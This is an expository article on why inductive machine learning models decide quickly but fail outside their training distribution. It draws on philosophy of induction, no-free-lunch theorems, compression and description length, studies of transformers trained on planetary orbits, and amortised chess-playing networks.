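# Inductive machine learning models: fast decisions from compressed data, and failure outside the training distribution

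## Induction, deduction and causal inference

In machine learning, engineers fit a program to examples instead of writing out its rules. To predict which borrowers will default, for example, a bank collects records of old loans and their outcomes, and a training procedure adjusts a formula until it reproduces those outcomes reasonably well. The bank then applies the formula to new applicants. Engineers build spam filters, image classifiers, language models and the newer weather forecasting systems in much the same way. Such models are inductive because they apply regularities in past examples to new cases. They answer quickly because most of the computation happens once, in training, but they can go badly wrong when the new cases differ from the old ones. Much of the argument about how far to trust them concerns what kind of inference they perform and what that kind of inference can guarantee.

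### Three inferences about a loaf of bread

A customer who has eaten a hundred dark-crusted loaves from one bakery, all of them nourishing, expects the next one to nourish too. This is induction, which Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* describes as inference from the observed to the unobserved, or to general laws. Henderson takes the bread example from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. The conclusion is probable at best, because the next loaf could be poisonous without contradicting anything about the first hundred.

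Deduction draws a conclusion from stated premises. For example, if every loaf from this bakery nourishes, and this loaf comes from this bakery, then this loaf nourishes. If the premises are true, the conclusion must be true, so it is as certain as they are. But the first premise also covers loaves that no one has eaten, and the customer's only evidence for it is the same hundred loaves.

Causal inference concerns what would happen if someone intervened to set a variable instead of observing the value it takes. Suppose the baker uses wholemeal flour for the dark loaves and white flour for the pale ones. Crust colour then predicts nourishment very well, and customers can use it to choose nourishing bread. But baking a white loaf until it darkens does not make it more nourishing, because the flour is still white. A record of crust colour and nourishment, however long, cannot by itself show whether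 dark crusts nourish or only accompany wholemeal flour. Finding out requires an experiment or some knowledge of how the loaves are made, and the reliability of the answer depends on the assumptions about what causes what.

Of the three, induction gives its conclusions the weakest support, and Hume argued that reasoning cannot justify it at all. Inferring what the next loaf will be like from earlier loaves assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Logic alone cannot establish that principle, since a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction. Experience cannot establish it either, because any argument from past experience to the future already relies on it. Henderson's survey shows that philosophers still disagree about whether this dilemma has a solution. Machine learning proceeds without one, replacing the general principle with a specific mathematical assumption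 about where examples come from.

### Training, testing and the assumption behind both

A training example is a pair: an input $x$ (the facts on a loan application) and the correct output $y$ (whether the borrower defaulted). The model is a function $f$ from inputs to outputs, and its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. A loss $\ell(f(x), y)$ measures how wrong one answer is; the simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. What the bank cares about is the risk, the average loss over all the cases that might come along,

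$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim D}\,[\ell(f(X),Y)],$$

where $D$ is the probability distribution that produces the cases. Nobody knows $D$, so nobody can compute the risk. The standard remedy is to compute the average loss on the $n$ examples in hand and to choose the function that makes it smallest:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_{f\in F}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i).$$

This is empirical risk minimisation. The set $F$ contains the candidate functions. For a neural network of a given design, $F$ contains one function for every possible setting of the parameters. Training searches $F$ by making many small adjustments to the parameters, each of which tends to lower the loss, but it does not necessarily find the exact minimum.

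Learning theory gives some reason to expect that a function with low loss on old examples will have low risk on new ones. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives a version of the usual theorem for 0/1 loss. If $F$ is finite, the expected risk of $\hat f$ exceeds that of the best function in $F$ by at most $\sqrt{\ln|F|/(2n)}$. With a million candidates and 10,000 examples, the bound is about 0.026, or 2.6 percentage points of error. Squaring the number of candidates to a trillion raises it only to 3.7 points. However, the theorem only compares $\hat f$ with the best candidate, which may be poor. The bound is also uninformative for large networks. A million parameters of 32 bits each allow $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ settings, and with a million examples the bound exceeds 3, while an error rate cannot exceed 1. Sophisticated measures of complexity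 can replace the raw count, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge a continuing debate over the lack of a good explanation for the success of deep networks.

In practice, engineers rely on a held-out test, setting some examples aside before training and measuring the model's error on them afterwards. If a model errs on 5% of 1,000 held-out examples, its true error rate is very probably between about 3.6% and 6.4%, however complicated the model is. Engineers can also use held-out examples to choose among models. Sterkenburg and Grünwald show that if an engineer trains $m$ algorithms on half of $n$ examples and keeps the one that does best on the other half, its expected risk is at most $\sqrt{\ln m/n}$ higher than that of the best of them. For 100 algorithms and 10,000 examples, this bound is 2.1 percentage points.

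All of these figures depend on the assumption that the training examples, the held-out examples and the future cases come independently from the same distribution $D$ (they are "independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d.). The bounds hold for any $D$, known or unknown, as long as it stays the same. The bank's held-out loans come from the same records as its training loans, so a low error on them is evidence about similar loans, but not about applicants in another country or in the next recession. New cases can differ from $D$ in which inputs occur or in how inputs relate to outcomes, and the usual guarantee covers neither kind of change. The model may still do well on such cases, but this theorem gives no reason to expect it.

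### Why the data never settle the unseen cases

More data does not make the assumption unnecessary, as an example from the twentieth-century American philosopher Nelson Goodman shows. A thing is "grue" if someone examines it before some future time $t$ and it is green, or if nobody examines it before $t$ and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The hypotheses that all emeralds are green and that all emeralds are grue fit these observations equally well, but an emerald first examined after $t$ would be green under the first and blue under the second. Examining more emeralds before $t$ does not help to choose between the hypotheses, since each new green emerald fits both.

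The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) explains why "grue" can't be dismissed just because its definition contains a date. Suppose a companion word, "bleen", describes things that are blue if examined before $t$ and green otherwise. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define green as "examined before $t$ and grue, or not so examined and bleen", so for that speaker the definition of "green" contains the date. The two vocabularies are formally symmetrical, so no rule about the form of words picks out the right one. Goodman's own answer was that people favour "green" because it is entrenched, meaning that they have used it in many more past predictions. This fairly describes what people do, but it does not show that emeralds examined after $t$ will be green.

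The same point follows from counting. Sterkenburg and Grünwald imagine predicting whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty from three yes/no features: temperature, colour and smell. Three digits describe each bowl in that order, with 1 for hot, bright and not reeking, and 0 for the opposites. There are $2^3 = 8$ kinds of bowl and $2^8 = 256$ ways of labelling them tasty or not. If someone has tried every kind except 110 and 111, and none of the six was tasty, four labellings agree with all six observations, one for each way of labelling the two untried kinds. The table shows how two possible guesses score against each of the four.

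| Truth about 110 and 111 | Guess: neither is tasty | Guess: only 111 is tasty |
|---|---|---|
| Neither is tasty | 2 of 2 right | 1 of 2 right |
| Only 111 is tasty | 1 of 2 right | 2 of 2 right |
| Only 110 is tasty | 1 of 2 right | 0 of 2 right |
| Both are tasty | 0 of 2 right | 1 of 2 right |
| Average | 1 of 2 right | 1 of 2 right |

The other two guesses also average one half. If the four possibilities count equally, guessing that the remaining two bowls are bad has no advantage, even though the first six were all bad.

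The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer established in the 1990s, extends this count to learning in general. Let $A$ be any algorithm that turns a sample $S$ of $n$ labelled examples into a classifier with two possible outputs, and let $L_{D\setminus S}$ be the classifier's error on inputs outside the sample. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{D\sim U,\ S\sim D^n}\left[L_{D\setminus S}(A(S))\right] = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

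where $U$ spreads probability uniformly over all possible learning situations. Averaged in that way, every algorithm does as well as a coin toss. Wolpert drew the conclusion that standard methods have no more formal justification than their opposites, so that choosing the model with the best held-out score is on a par with choosing the one with the worst. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) applies this to scientists: two researchers who pick from the same set of favourite algorithms by different fixed rules are themselves two learning algorithms, and there is no a priori basis for preferring one's hypothesis to the other's.

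Most replies attack the uniform average, on the grounds that real problems are not spread evenly over everything that is logically possible. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) says that learning has a chance only if one excludes the artificial cases. In the oatmeal table, giving the four completions equal weight means assuming that the six known bowls carry no information about the other two, and it soon follows that nobody can learn anything. Sterkenburg and Grünwald credit this diagnosis to earlier computer scientists and agree with it, but they think the reply usually concedes too much. Wolpert never denied that real problems are unevenly distributed. He asked his critics to justify their belief in a particular uneven distribution, and they looked for a justification that nobody knows how to give. Sterkenburg and Grünwald would instead ask Wolpert to justify the uniform weighting, since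 he offers no good reason for it or for any other probability distribution over possible worlds.

A weaker and more useful statement still holds, which is that for any algorithm that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. Every learner therefore needs an inductive bias, meaning whatever makes it prefer one rule over another that fits the data equally well. In the oatmeal example, two learners with different biases give opposite answers from the same data. The first learner has a set $F$ containing only the two constant rules ("always tasty", "never tasty") and the rules that use a single feature. The six bad bowls eliminate everything except "never tasty", so it labels 111 not tasty. The second learner has the rules under which a bowl is tasty exactly when all the features on some list are 1. The observations leave two candidates,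 "hot and bright" and "hot, bright and not reeking", and both label 111 tasty.

On this view, an algorithm such as empirical risk minimisation takes two inputs, the data and the set $F$ of candidate functions, and it makes good use of both under the i.i.d. assumption. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that the reverse procedure, which picks the function with the most training errors, approaches the worst member of $F$ at the same rate as the ordinary procedure approaches the best. This is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem. When labels are random, nearly every member of a modest $F$ is wrong about half the time, so getting close to the best of them doesn't help. Good performance therefore depends on the choice of $F$, and knowledge of the particular problem, rather than the theorem, has to justify that choice. Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that the division between the algorithm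 and $F$ is less clear for deep networks, because the bias lies partly in the method and nobody has specified it as a set of candidate functions.

### Transduction, and a clash of words

A task may not require a function that covers every possible input. Vladimir Vapnik, one of the founders of statistical learning theory, argued for going directly from the known cases to the new one without first fitting a general function, an approach he called transduction. In a toy example, two labelled points lie on a line, an A at 0 and a B at 10, and the method gives the same label to points linked by a chain of small gaps. If the new points are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, they form a chain with 0, so the point at 6 gets an A. If they are 6, 7, 8 and 9, the chain connects to 10 instead, and the point at 6 gets a B. The label at 6 depends on the other new points, so no single function from positions to labels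 can give both answers.

Philosophers use "induction" more broadly than the dictionary definition, which is inference from particular instances to a general law. They count Hume's inference from past loaves of bread to the next loaf as induction, though it states no general law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, in the version before Henderson's, rejects the dictionary definition as too narrow.

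Machine learning has since come to use these words in a more confusing way. In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) follow Vapnik in using "induction" to mean applying a map fixed by training, and "transduction" to mean reasoning about the specific instance when the question is asked. They focus mainly on problems whose solutions can be checked, such as writing code that must pass given tests. A solver could in principle try every candidate until one passes, so past experience saves time but does not improve accuracy. They add that most real problems mix the two kinds of inference.

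Researchers working on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) use the terms almost the other way round. In each ARC puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some transformation, and must produce the "after" grid for a new input. Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, define induction as first finding an explicit function that reproduces the example pairs, in their case a Python program, and then running it on the new input. They define transduction as predicting the output grid directly with a neural network. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) and *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) use the same definitions.

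A network that takes in a puzzle and outputs the answer grid in one pass performs transduction in ARC terms. In Achille and Soatto's terms it is closer to induction, because it applies a map that was fixed during training. A system that writes a program for this one puzzle, tests it on the examples and tries again performs induction for the ARC researchers and transduction for Achille and Soatto. They disagree about whether the general rule is the trained network, which is used for all puzzles, or the program, which is used for one. People who call ordinary machine learning models inductive are treating the trained model as the general rule, since it is fitted to past examples and then applied to new cases.

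An explicit program has a practical advantage because anyone can run it on the example pairs and discard it if it fails. But Li and colleagues found that about 9% of the programs that reproduced every example pair gave the wrong answer for the new grid, which makes them practical examples of grue-like rules. The other 91% were right after a handful of examples each, which reflects how well the system's inductive bias suited the puzzles.

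## How training compresses data into a model

A program that reproduces the example pairs of an ARC puzzle is also a short description of them. Most trained models cannot reproduce their examples exactly, but they allow the examples to be stored in fewer bits. The number of bits saved measures how well the model predicts.

### Prediction and code length

If a model assigns probability $p$ to an event, an ideal code can record that event in $-\log_2 p$ bits. An event with probability 1/2 takes one bit, one with probability 1/8 takes three, and a near-certain event takes almost none. If the bank's model gives an applicant a 2% chance of default, recording a repayment takes 0.03 bits and recording a default takes 5.6. The average code length over all the loans is the log loss, which engineers often use as the loss $\ell$ in training. When training lowers the log loss, it shortens the average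 code for a loan outcome by the same amount.

Arithmetic coding comes within two bits of the ideal length for a whole message. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with the string AIXI, using an alphabet of only A, I and X. Sender and receiver hold the same model. The sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 in proportion to the model's probabilities for the first letter, which gives A the stretch from 0 to 0.45. The sender then divides that stretch using the probabilities for a letter that follows A. The letter I gets 60% of it, from 0.09 to 0.36. The sender repeats this for the remaining letters, ending with the stretch from 0.322 to 0.341. Its width, 0.019, is the product of the four letters' probabilities, so the ideal length is $-\log_2 0.019$, or about 5.7 bits. The sender transmits 0101010, seven bits that identify a number in that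 stretch, whereas ordinary text encoding would take 32. The receiver divides the interval in the same way to recover the letters.

If the data follow a distribution $D$ and the model gives each outcome $x$ the probability $q(x)$, the expected cost of an outcome is the cross-entropy,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[-\log_2 q(x)] = H(D) + \mathrm{KL}(D\,\|\,q).$$

The entropy $H(D)$ is the lowest average length that any code can reach. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra length from using $q$ in place of $D$, and it is zero only when the two match. Developers train language models to minimise the same average length for the next token (a word or a piece of one), so training a language model and building a text compressor are the same task. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) traces the discussion of this equivalence back to Claude Shannon's papers of 1948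 and 1951.

### Counting the model as well as the data

The receiver can decode the message only with the sender's model, so a fair count includes the bits needed to send the model. The minimum description length principle, which the information theorist Jorma Rissanen developed, picks the model that makes the total shortest. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, write the total as

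$$L(x) = \min_{H\in\mathcal{H}}\ \left[\,L(H) - \log_2 P(x\mid H)\,\right],$$

where $L(H)$ is the number of bits that describe the model $H$, and the other term is the number that describe the data $x$ once the receiver has $H$. A more complicated model is worth having only if it saves more on the data than it costs to describe.

Without a model, a record of a thousand coin flips, 900 of them heads, takes 1,000 bits, one per flip. With a model that gives heads a probability of 0.9, each head takes 0.152 bits and each tail 3.32, so the data take about 469 bits. The model is a single number, and about 5 bits ($\tfrac12\log_2 1000$) describe it accurately enough by picking out one of 32 evenly spaced values. Rounding 0.9 to 29/32 adds only 0.3 bits to the data part, so further digits would add more bits than they save. The model and data together take about 474 bits. A model that lists all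 thousand outcomes reduces the data part to zero but takes 1,000 bits itself, so memorising the record does not compress it.

Suppose someone then swaps the coin for a fair one. The old model still uses 0.152 bits for each head and 3.32 for each tail, so the next thousand flips take about 1,737 bits, compared with 1,000 with no model. The old model saves bits only while heads make up more than about 73% of the flips. No one could have predicted the swap from the first thousand flips. A regularity that is about to end shortens the code for past data just as much as one that will last. This is partly why models learn shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in training but not elsewhere.

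A preference for short descriptions is an inductive bias, and it partially answers Goodman's puzzle about grue. The rule "heads 90% of the time up to flip 1,000 and 50% afterwards" fits the record as well as the constant rule does, but it takes more bits to state. However, a rule's length depends on the language used to state it. Finzi and colleagues note that the length of the shortest program that produces a given set of data differs between two general-purpose programming languages by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the data. That constant matters little when the data run to billions of bits. But the "green" and "grue" rules may differ in length by only a few bits, so switching to a language with "grue" and "bleen" as its basic words can make the "grue" rule shorter.

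### Language models as compressors

Delétang and colleagues measured how well language models compress data when combined with arithmetic coding. They took a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech, cut it into pieces of 2,048 bytes, and fed the images and speech to the models as if each byte were a character of text. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original, excluding the size of the model. PNG and FLAC are standard lossless formats for images and audio, and gzip is a general-purpose compression program. For all three, the table shows the better of two settings. Chinchilla is a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, trained mainly on text. The small transformer (transformers are the network design behind most language models) has 3.2 million parameters, and the researchers trained it only on 100 megabytes of Wikipedia.

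| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Random bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3% | 68.6% | 36.4% | 100.0% |
| PNG | 42.9% | 58.5% | 32.2% | 100.0% |
| FLAC | 88.9% | 60.9% | 30.3% | 107.2% |
| Small transformer | 17.0% | 215.8% | 228.2% | 224.0% |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3% | 48.0% | 21.0% | 100.8% |

The paper's abstract reports better figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% on images and 16.4% on speech. On either set of figures, a text model compressed images better than PNG and speech better than FLAC. Its parameters stayed fixed, but it predicts each byte from the bytes before it, so its predictions adapt to the regularities of each piece of data.

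The small transformer more than doubled the size of the images and speech, for the same reason that the biased-coin model fails on a fair coin. It gave high probabilities to bytes that are common in Wikipedia and rare elsewhere. Fitting the training distribution more closely did not reliably improve compression of other data. Going from 200,000 parameters to 800,000 improved compression of both text and images. Going from 800,000 to 3.2 million reduced the compressed text from 21.7% to 17.0% of its original size but increased the compressed images from 185% to 216%.

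Chinchilla's advantage disappears when the compressed size includes the model. At two bytes per parameter, the model occupies 140 gigabytes, so the two-part code for one gigabyte of data is about 14,000% of the data's original size. Such a model could save space overall only with terabytes of data.

Later work also narrowed the claim about audio. The speech recordings had 8 bits per sample, a lower quality than people usually distribute. Long, Novack and Donahue (2026), in *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio*, tested 16-bit and 24-bit recordings too. On 16-bit commercial music, FLAC reduced the files to 57% of their size, while Llama 2, a text model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, reduced them only to 79%. Llama 2 did worse than FLAC on every 16-bit and 24-bit collection. Long and colleagues also trained transformers on audio, which beat FLAC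 by 18% on average at 16 bits but did 9% worse at 24. They suggest that the lowest bits of 24-bit recordings contain a lot of inaudible noise, for which FLAC's code may already be nearly optimal.

### Structure and noise in the code

Since noise takes up bits without teaching a model anything, the length of the code is a poor guide to how much a model has learned. Finzi and colleagues propose to separate the two. Among all programs that run within a time limit $T$, let $P^*$ be the one that minimises the expected two-part code, $|P| + \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P(X)]$. They call the length of that program the epiplexity of the data, and the cost of the data given the program the time-bounded entropy:

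$$S_T(X) = |P^*|, \qquad H_T(X) = \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P^*(X)].$$

In the coin example, the epiplexity is about 5 bits plus a short program for handling biased coins, and the 469 bits are entropy. A file of random bytes has high entropy and almost no epiplexity, and an endlessly repeated pattern has little of either.

The time limit matters because some regularities take too much computation to find. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a short key into a long string of random-looking bits. A learner with unlimited time could search for the key and compress the string to just the program and the key. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no fast program can do this, so for a learner with limited computation the string is nearly all entropy.

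Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. In their simpler method, they plot the log loss during training and measure the area between the curve and its final level. The network has learned little structure if the loss falls quickly and flattens, or never falls, and a lot if the loss declines steadily for a long time. By a stricter variant of this measure, web text held more structure than chess games, and chess games held more than a set of small images, in which over 99% of the information was random.

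Finzi and colleagues also trained transformers on chess games in two formats, with the moves placed either before or after the final board position. Predicting the board from the moves only requires playing them through, but predicting the moves from the final board is harder. The harder format resulted in a higher log loss and a higher epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, the networks from the two formats did equally well at chess puzzles, but those trained on the harder format were clearly better at judging which side was ahead, even though they had compressed their original training data less well. They warn that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee better performance on a new task, because the structure a network has learned may be irrelevant to that task.

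### The argument from compression to mechanism

Some people expect much more from compression. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested in 2019 that a model which can predict the name of the culprit at the end of a murder mystery must have worked out who did it. Generalised, the argument is that good enough compression has to recover the mechanism behind the data:

1. A model that predicts better gives a shorter code for the data.
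2. A fairly simple mechanism produced the data, so with enough data the shortest code states that mechanism and then adds only what it leaves open, such as starting conditions and noise.
3. With enough data and a large enough network, training comes close to the shortest code.
4. A model that encodes the data about as briefly as the mechanism does must contain the mechanism, and can apply it to new questions.

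If all four hold, an excellent predictor should continue to work on out-of-distribution cases as long as the mechanism stays the same.

The link between prediction and code length is a mathematical fact. The claim about simple mechanisms is an assumption about the world, but it has a theorem behind it. The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff defined an ideal predictor $S$ that averages over every predictor anyone could program, giving a predictor $q$ with a program of $\ell(q)$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$. As Delétang and colleagues show, it follows that for any data $x$ and any such $q$,

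$$-\log_2 S(x) \le -\log_2 q(x) + \ell(q).$$

Suppose that $q$ is the true mechanism and its program takes 10,000 bits. The ideal predictor's code for the data is then at most 10,000 bits longer than the mechanism's, however much data arrives. Over a billion observations, the excess is at most 0.00001 bits per observation. However, no computer can calculate $S$ exactly. The inequality also bounds only the total code length of the data that arrive, so it does not guarantee good answers to questions of a different kind.

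Whether real training approaches the shortest code depends on the amount of computation. Finzi and colleagues tested this on a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell from its own value and those of its two neighbours. The rule they chose, rule 54, takes only eight bits to specify but generates complex patterns that move along the row and collide. They trained transformers to predict the row several steps later. As computation increased, networks that had to give the final row directly reached longer and longer descriptions, apparently by learning more kinds of pattern and what happens when they collide. Networks that could write out the intermediate rows did worse with little computation, but beyond a threshold their total code suddenly became much shorter, probably because they had begun to apply the eight-bit rule step by step.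 Finzi and colleagues consider this case unusual, and expect that more computation on natural data will normally reveal more structure instead of a short underlying rule.

The last step of the argument is the weakest, because two programs can make the same predictions on the training distribution and disagree elsewhere, as the green and grue rules do. A good predictor may also need skills that the mechanism that produced the data lacks. Finzi and colleagues point out that a murder mystery writer may have picked the culprit first and invented the evidence afterwards, so a predictor has to perform a deduction that the writer never did.

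### A transformer trained on planetary orbits

Planetary motion allows a direct test of that last step because it has two good descriptions. Johannes Kepler described the orbits as ellipses with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force $F \propto m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the two bodies and $r$ is the distance between them. The same law applies to many problems besides orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that learns to predict orbits also learns anything like Newton's law.

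They simulated ten million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at regular intervals. They divided each axis into 7,000 bins to turn the positions into tokens, which gave 20 billion tokens of training data. The transformer had 109 million parameters and learned to predict the next position. Its predictions on new solar systems were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) above 0.9999. One step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that every planet stays where it was.

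Good predictions don't show which description a network relies on, so Vafa and colleagues designed an "inductive bias probe" to test this. In Newtonian mechanics, the state of a system consists of its masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which determine what happens next. The researchers made 100 datasets of 100 examples each, with outputs given by a different linear function of the state in each dataset. They then trained a separate copy of the transformer further on each dataset. A hundred examples don't determine the outputs for most inputs, so a copy's outputs on new inputs reflect its inductive bias. If the network relied on the Newtonian state, each copy would give similar outputs for inputs with similar states. The transformer's results poorly matched those of an "oracle", a simple model that received the true state directly. The transformer often gave different outputs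 for similar states and similar outputs for different ones.

The researchers also tested the force law by further training the transformer to predict the strength of the gravitational force in 9,000 simulated systems. They included two force values from each of 1,000 test systems in the training data, so the transformer only had to work out the effect of distance. They then ran symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits, on its predictions. Five random samples of the test data produced five different formulas, and none was Newton's. One was $F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, and three of the five did not involve distance at all. When the researchers repeated the procedure with a simple nearest-neighbour model that was given the true state, the search recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

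Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But all five samples were drawn at random from one test set, so a more cautious reading is that its predictions follow no simple formula and the search fitted a different chance pattern each time. In either case, the transformer's almost perfect prediction of orbits did not extend to forces. The result also held with different data, ten million systems of two bodies of similar mass, for which the search returned $F\propto m_1/e^{r}$. In a smaller test, the researchers gave three commercial language models of 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions from an orbit and ten force values, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' estimates for the remaining points were poor, though the test covered only five solar systems.

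Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict the next move in the board game Othello from the moves so far, and the predicted moves were nearly always legal. When they trained these networks further to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions were often wrong but still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true board. This suggests that the networks had kept the distinctions that matter for the next move and lost some of the others. The next-move training also helped with a new task, saying which player had more pieces on the board. A transformer with that training was right 96% of the time, against 75% for one without it.

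### Ellipses or forces

The transformer did not need to find a force to predict the orbits. The simulation left out the pull between planets, so every orbit was an exact ellipse, and a network could predict every position by fitting the ellipse and following it at the right speed. Newton's law would not shorten the code for the positions any further.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to particular inductive biases and changed three of them. The first was the division into 7,000 bins. Each bin starts with its own random list of numbers inside the network, so neighbouring positions are initially as unrelated as distant ones. Even in the trained transformer that Vafa and colleagues had released, the best linear readout recovered the coordinates with an $R^2$ of only 0.86. A network that cannot represent distances accurately can hardly compute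 a force that depends on them, so Liu and colleagues gave their network the coordinates as continuous numbers.

This caused small errors to accumulate when the network predicted from its own earlier predictions, and simulated planets fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the past positions during training taught the network to correct such errors. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every training set size.

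Even so, the network did not settle on Newton's description. Liu and colleagues looked inside it with linear probes, which test whether a weighted sum of a network's internal values reproduces a given quantity. With 100 past positions as input, the network encoded the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2$ about 0.998), but the force only at about 0.9. They then cut the input to the two most recent positions. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, Newton's law gives approximately

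$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} - \Delta t^2\,\frac{GM\,\vec r_t}{\lVert\vec r_t\rVert^3},$$

where $\vec r_t$ is the planet's position relative to the star, $G$ is the gravitational constant and $M$ is the star's mass. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line and the last adds the pull of gravity, so two positions are enough. With this restriction the force probe rose to about 0.999, and the fit for the ellipse fell to about 0.9.

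The network that encoded ellipses also predicted better. Liu and colleagues found that longer inputs gave lower errors, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force computed from two. If we chose the network with the more accurate predictions, and so the shorter code length, we would therefore choose the one that represents the force less well. This counts against the claim that the best compressor must contain the mechanism.

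The experiment shows that a general-purpose transformer can represent the force, given a suitable inductive bias. But the researchers chose an input of two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law. Their data were also simpler than those of Vafa and colleagues, with one planet per system and the same value of $GM$ in every system, so the force depended only on the planet's position. The evidence for the two-position network comes from linear probes, which show that a network encodes a quantity. They do not test whether the network uses that quantity on new tasks, as the inductive bias probe does.

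With different training data, forces might also have been the better way to compress the orbits. Neither group trained on systems in which several heavy planets pull noticeably on one another. Orbits in such systems are not exact ellipses, so a description in terms of forces would have compressed them further than ellipses could.

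## Why a trained model can decide fast

A network predicts a planet's next position with a fixed amount of arithmetic, whether it encodes the orbit as an ellipse or as the effect of a force. The long search for good parameters happened during training, and nobody has to repeat it for each new case. Engineers call this amortisation, after the accounting practice of spreading the cost of a purchase over the years of its use.

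### When training pays for itself

A cache also saves repeated work by storing past answers, but it helps only when exactly the same question comes back. A trained model can answer new questions too, but may get them wrong. A hand-written rule of thumb, such as refusing anyone who has missed three payments, is just as quick to apply, but someone has to think of it first. Distillation, which trains a model to reproduce the outputs of another, usually slower system, is one way to amortise that system's work. Amortisation does not require a teacher, though, and the bank's model learns instead from what borrowers did.

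Let $C_{\text{train}}$ be the full cost of producing the model, including its data. Let $c_{\text{slow}}$ be the cost of one decision by the slow method and $c_{\text{fast}}$ the cost of one decision by the model. After $N$ decisions, the slow method has cost $N c_{\text{slow}}$ and the model has cost $C_{\text{train}} + N c_{\text{fast}}$. The two are equal when

$$N = \frac{C_{\text{train}}}{c_{\text{slow}} - c_{\text{fast}}}.$$

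Suppose a model costs the bank \$50,000 to build, a loan officer's review costs \$25, and each answer from the model costs one cent. The model pays for itself after about 2,001 applications. If the economy changes so much that the bank has to build a new model every year, it needs that many applications each year to break even.

This calculation assumes that both methods decide equally well. If the model makes one extra mistake per 1,000 decisions and each mistake costs \$10,000, errors add \$10 to the cost of each decision, and the break-even point rises to about 3,336 applications. With one extra mistake per 400 decisions, the model never pays for itself.

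### Chess without looking ahead

Chess programs normally choose a move by search. They try out moves, the opponent's replies and the replies to those, then judge the resulting positions. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang et al., 2024) tested how much of this work a network could do without searching.

The training data came from 10 million games on the website Lichess, which contained about 530 million different positions. Stockfish 16, a leading chess program, spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position and estimated the player's chance of winning after that move. This produced 15.3 billion labelled examples and would have taken a single processor about 8,864 days.

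The researchers then trained transformers of up to 270 million parameters on these labels. Each model took a position, written as 77 characters, and a possible move. The chance of winning, from 0% to 100%, was divided into 128 equal ranges, and the model gave a probability for each. Training raised the probability of the range that contained Stockfish's estimate and of its neighbours. To play, the program scores every legal move this way and picks the one with the highest expected chance of winning, without examining the opponent's replies.

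Chess players measure strength by Elo rating, on which a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about 91% of the points. The largest transformer reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.3% of the puzzle positions were in the training data, so the network cannot have done this by remembering positions.

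Against other programs on Lichess, the chess model reached a rating of only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that programs punish its occasional tactical blunders more severely than people do, and that people resign lost games that programs would play on. People and programs also rarely play each other there, so their ratings may not be comparable. The model also had some help from search. It tended to switch between winning plans in overwhelmingly won positions, so the researchers let Stockfish, which searches, choose among the model's top moves there.

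A tournament between programs gives a fairer comparison. DeepMind's AlphaZero and the open-source Leela Chess Zero learned by playing against themselves. Each has a policy network that proposes moves and a value network that evaluates positions, and normally combines them with search.

| Player | Search | Average time per move | Tournament Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | no | 57 ms | 2299 |
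| AlphaZero, policy network only | no | 4.5 ms | 1777 |
| AlphaZero | yes | 293 ms | 2470 |
| Leela, policy network only | no | 4.3 ms | 2292 |
| Leela, value network only | no | 117 ms | 2418 |
| Leela | yes | 116 ms | 2858 |
| Stockfish, 50 ms for each legal move (the teacher) | yes | 1,525 ms | 2711 |
| Stockfish, 1.5 s for each position | yes | 1,501 ms | 2935 |

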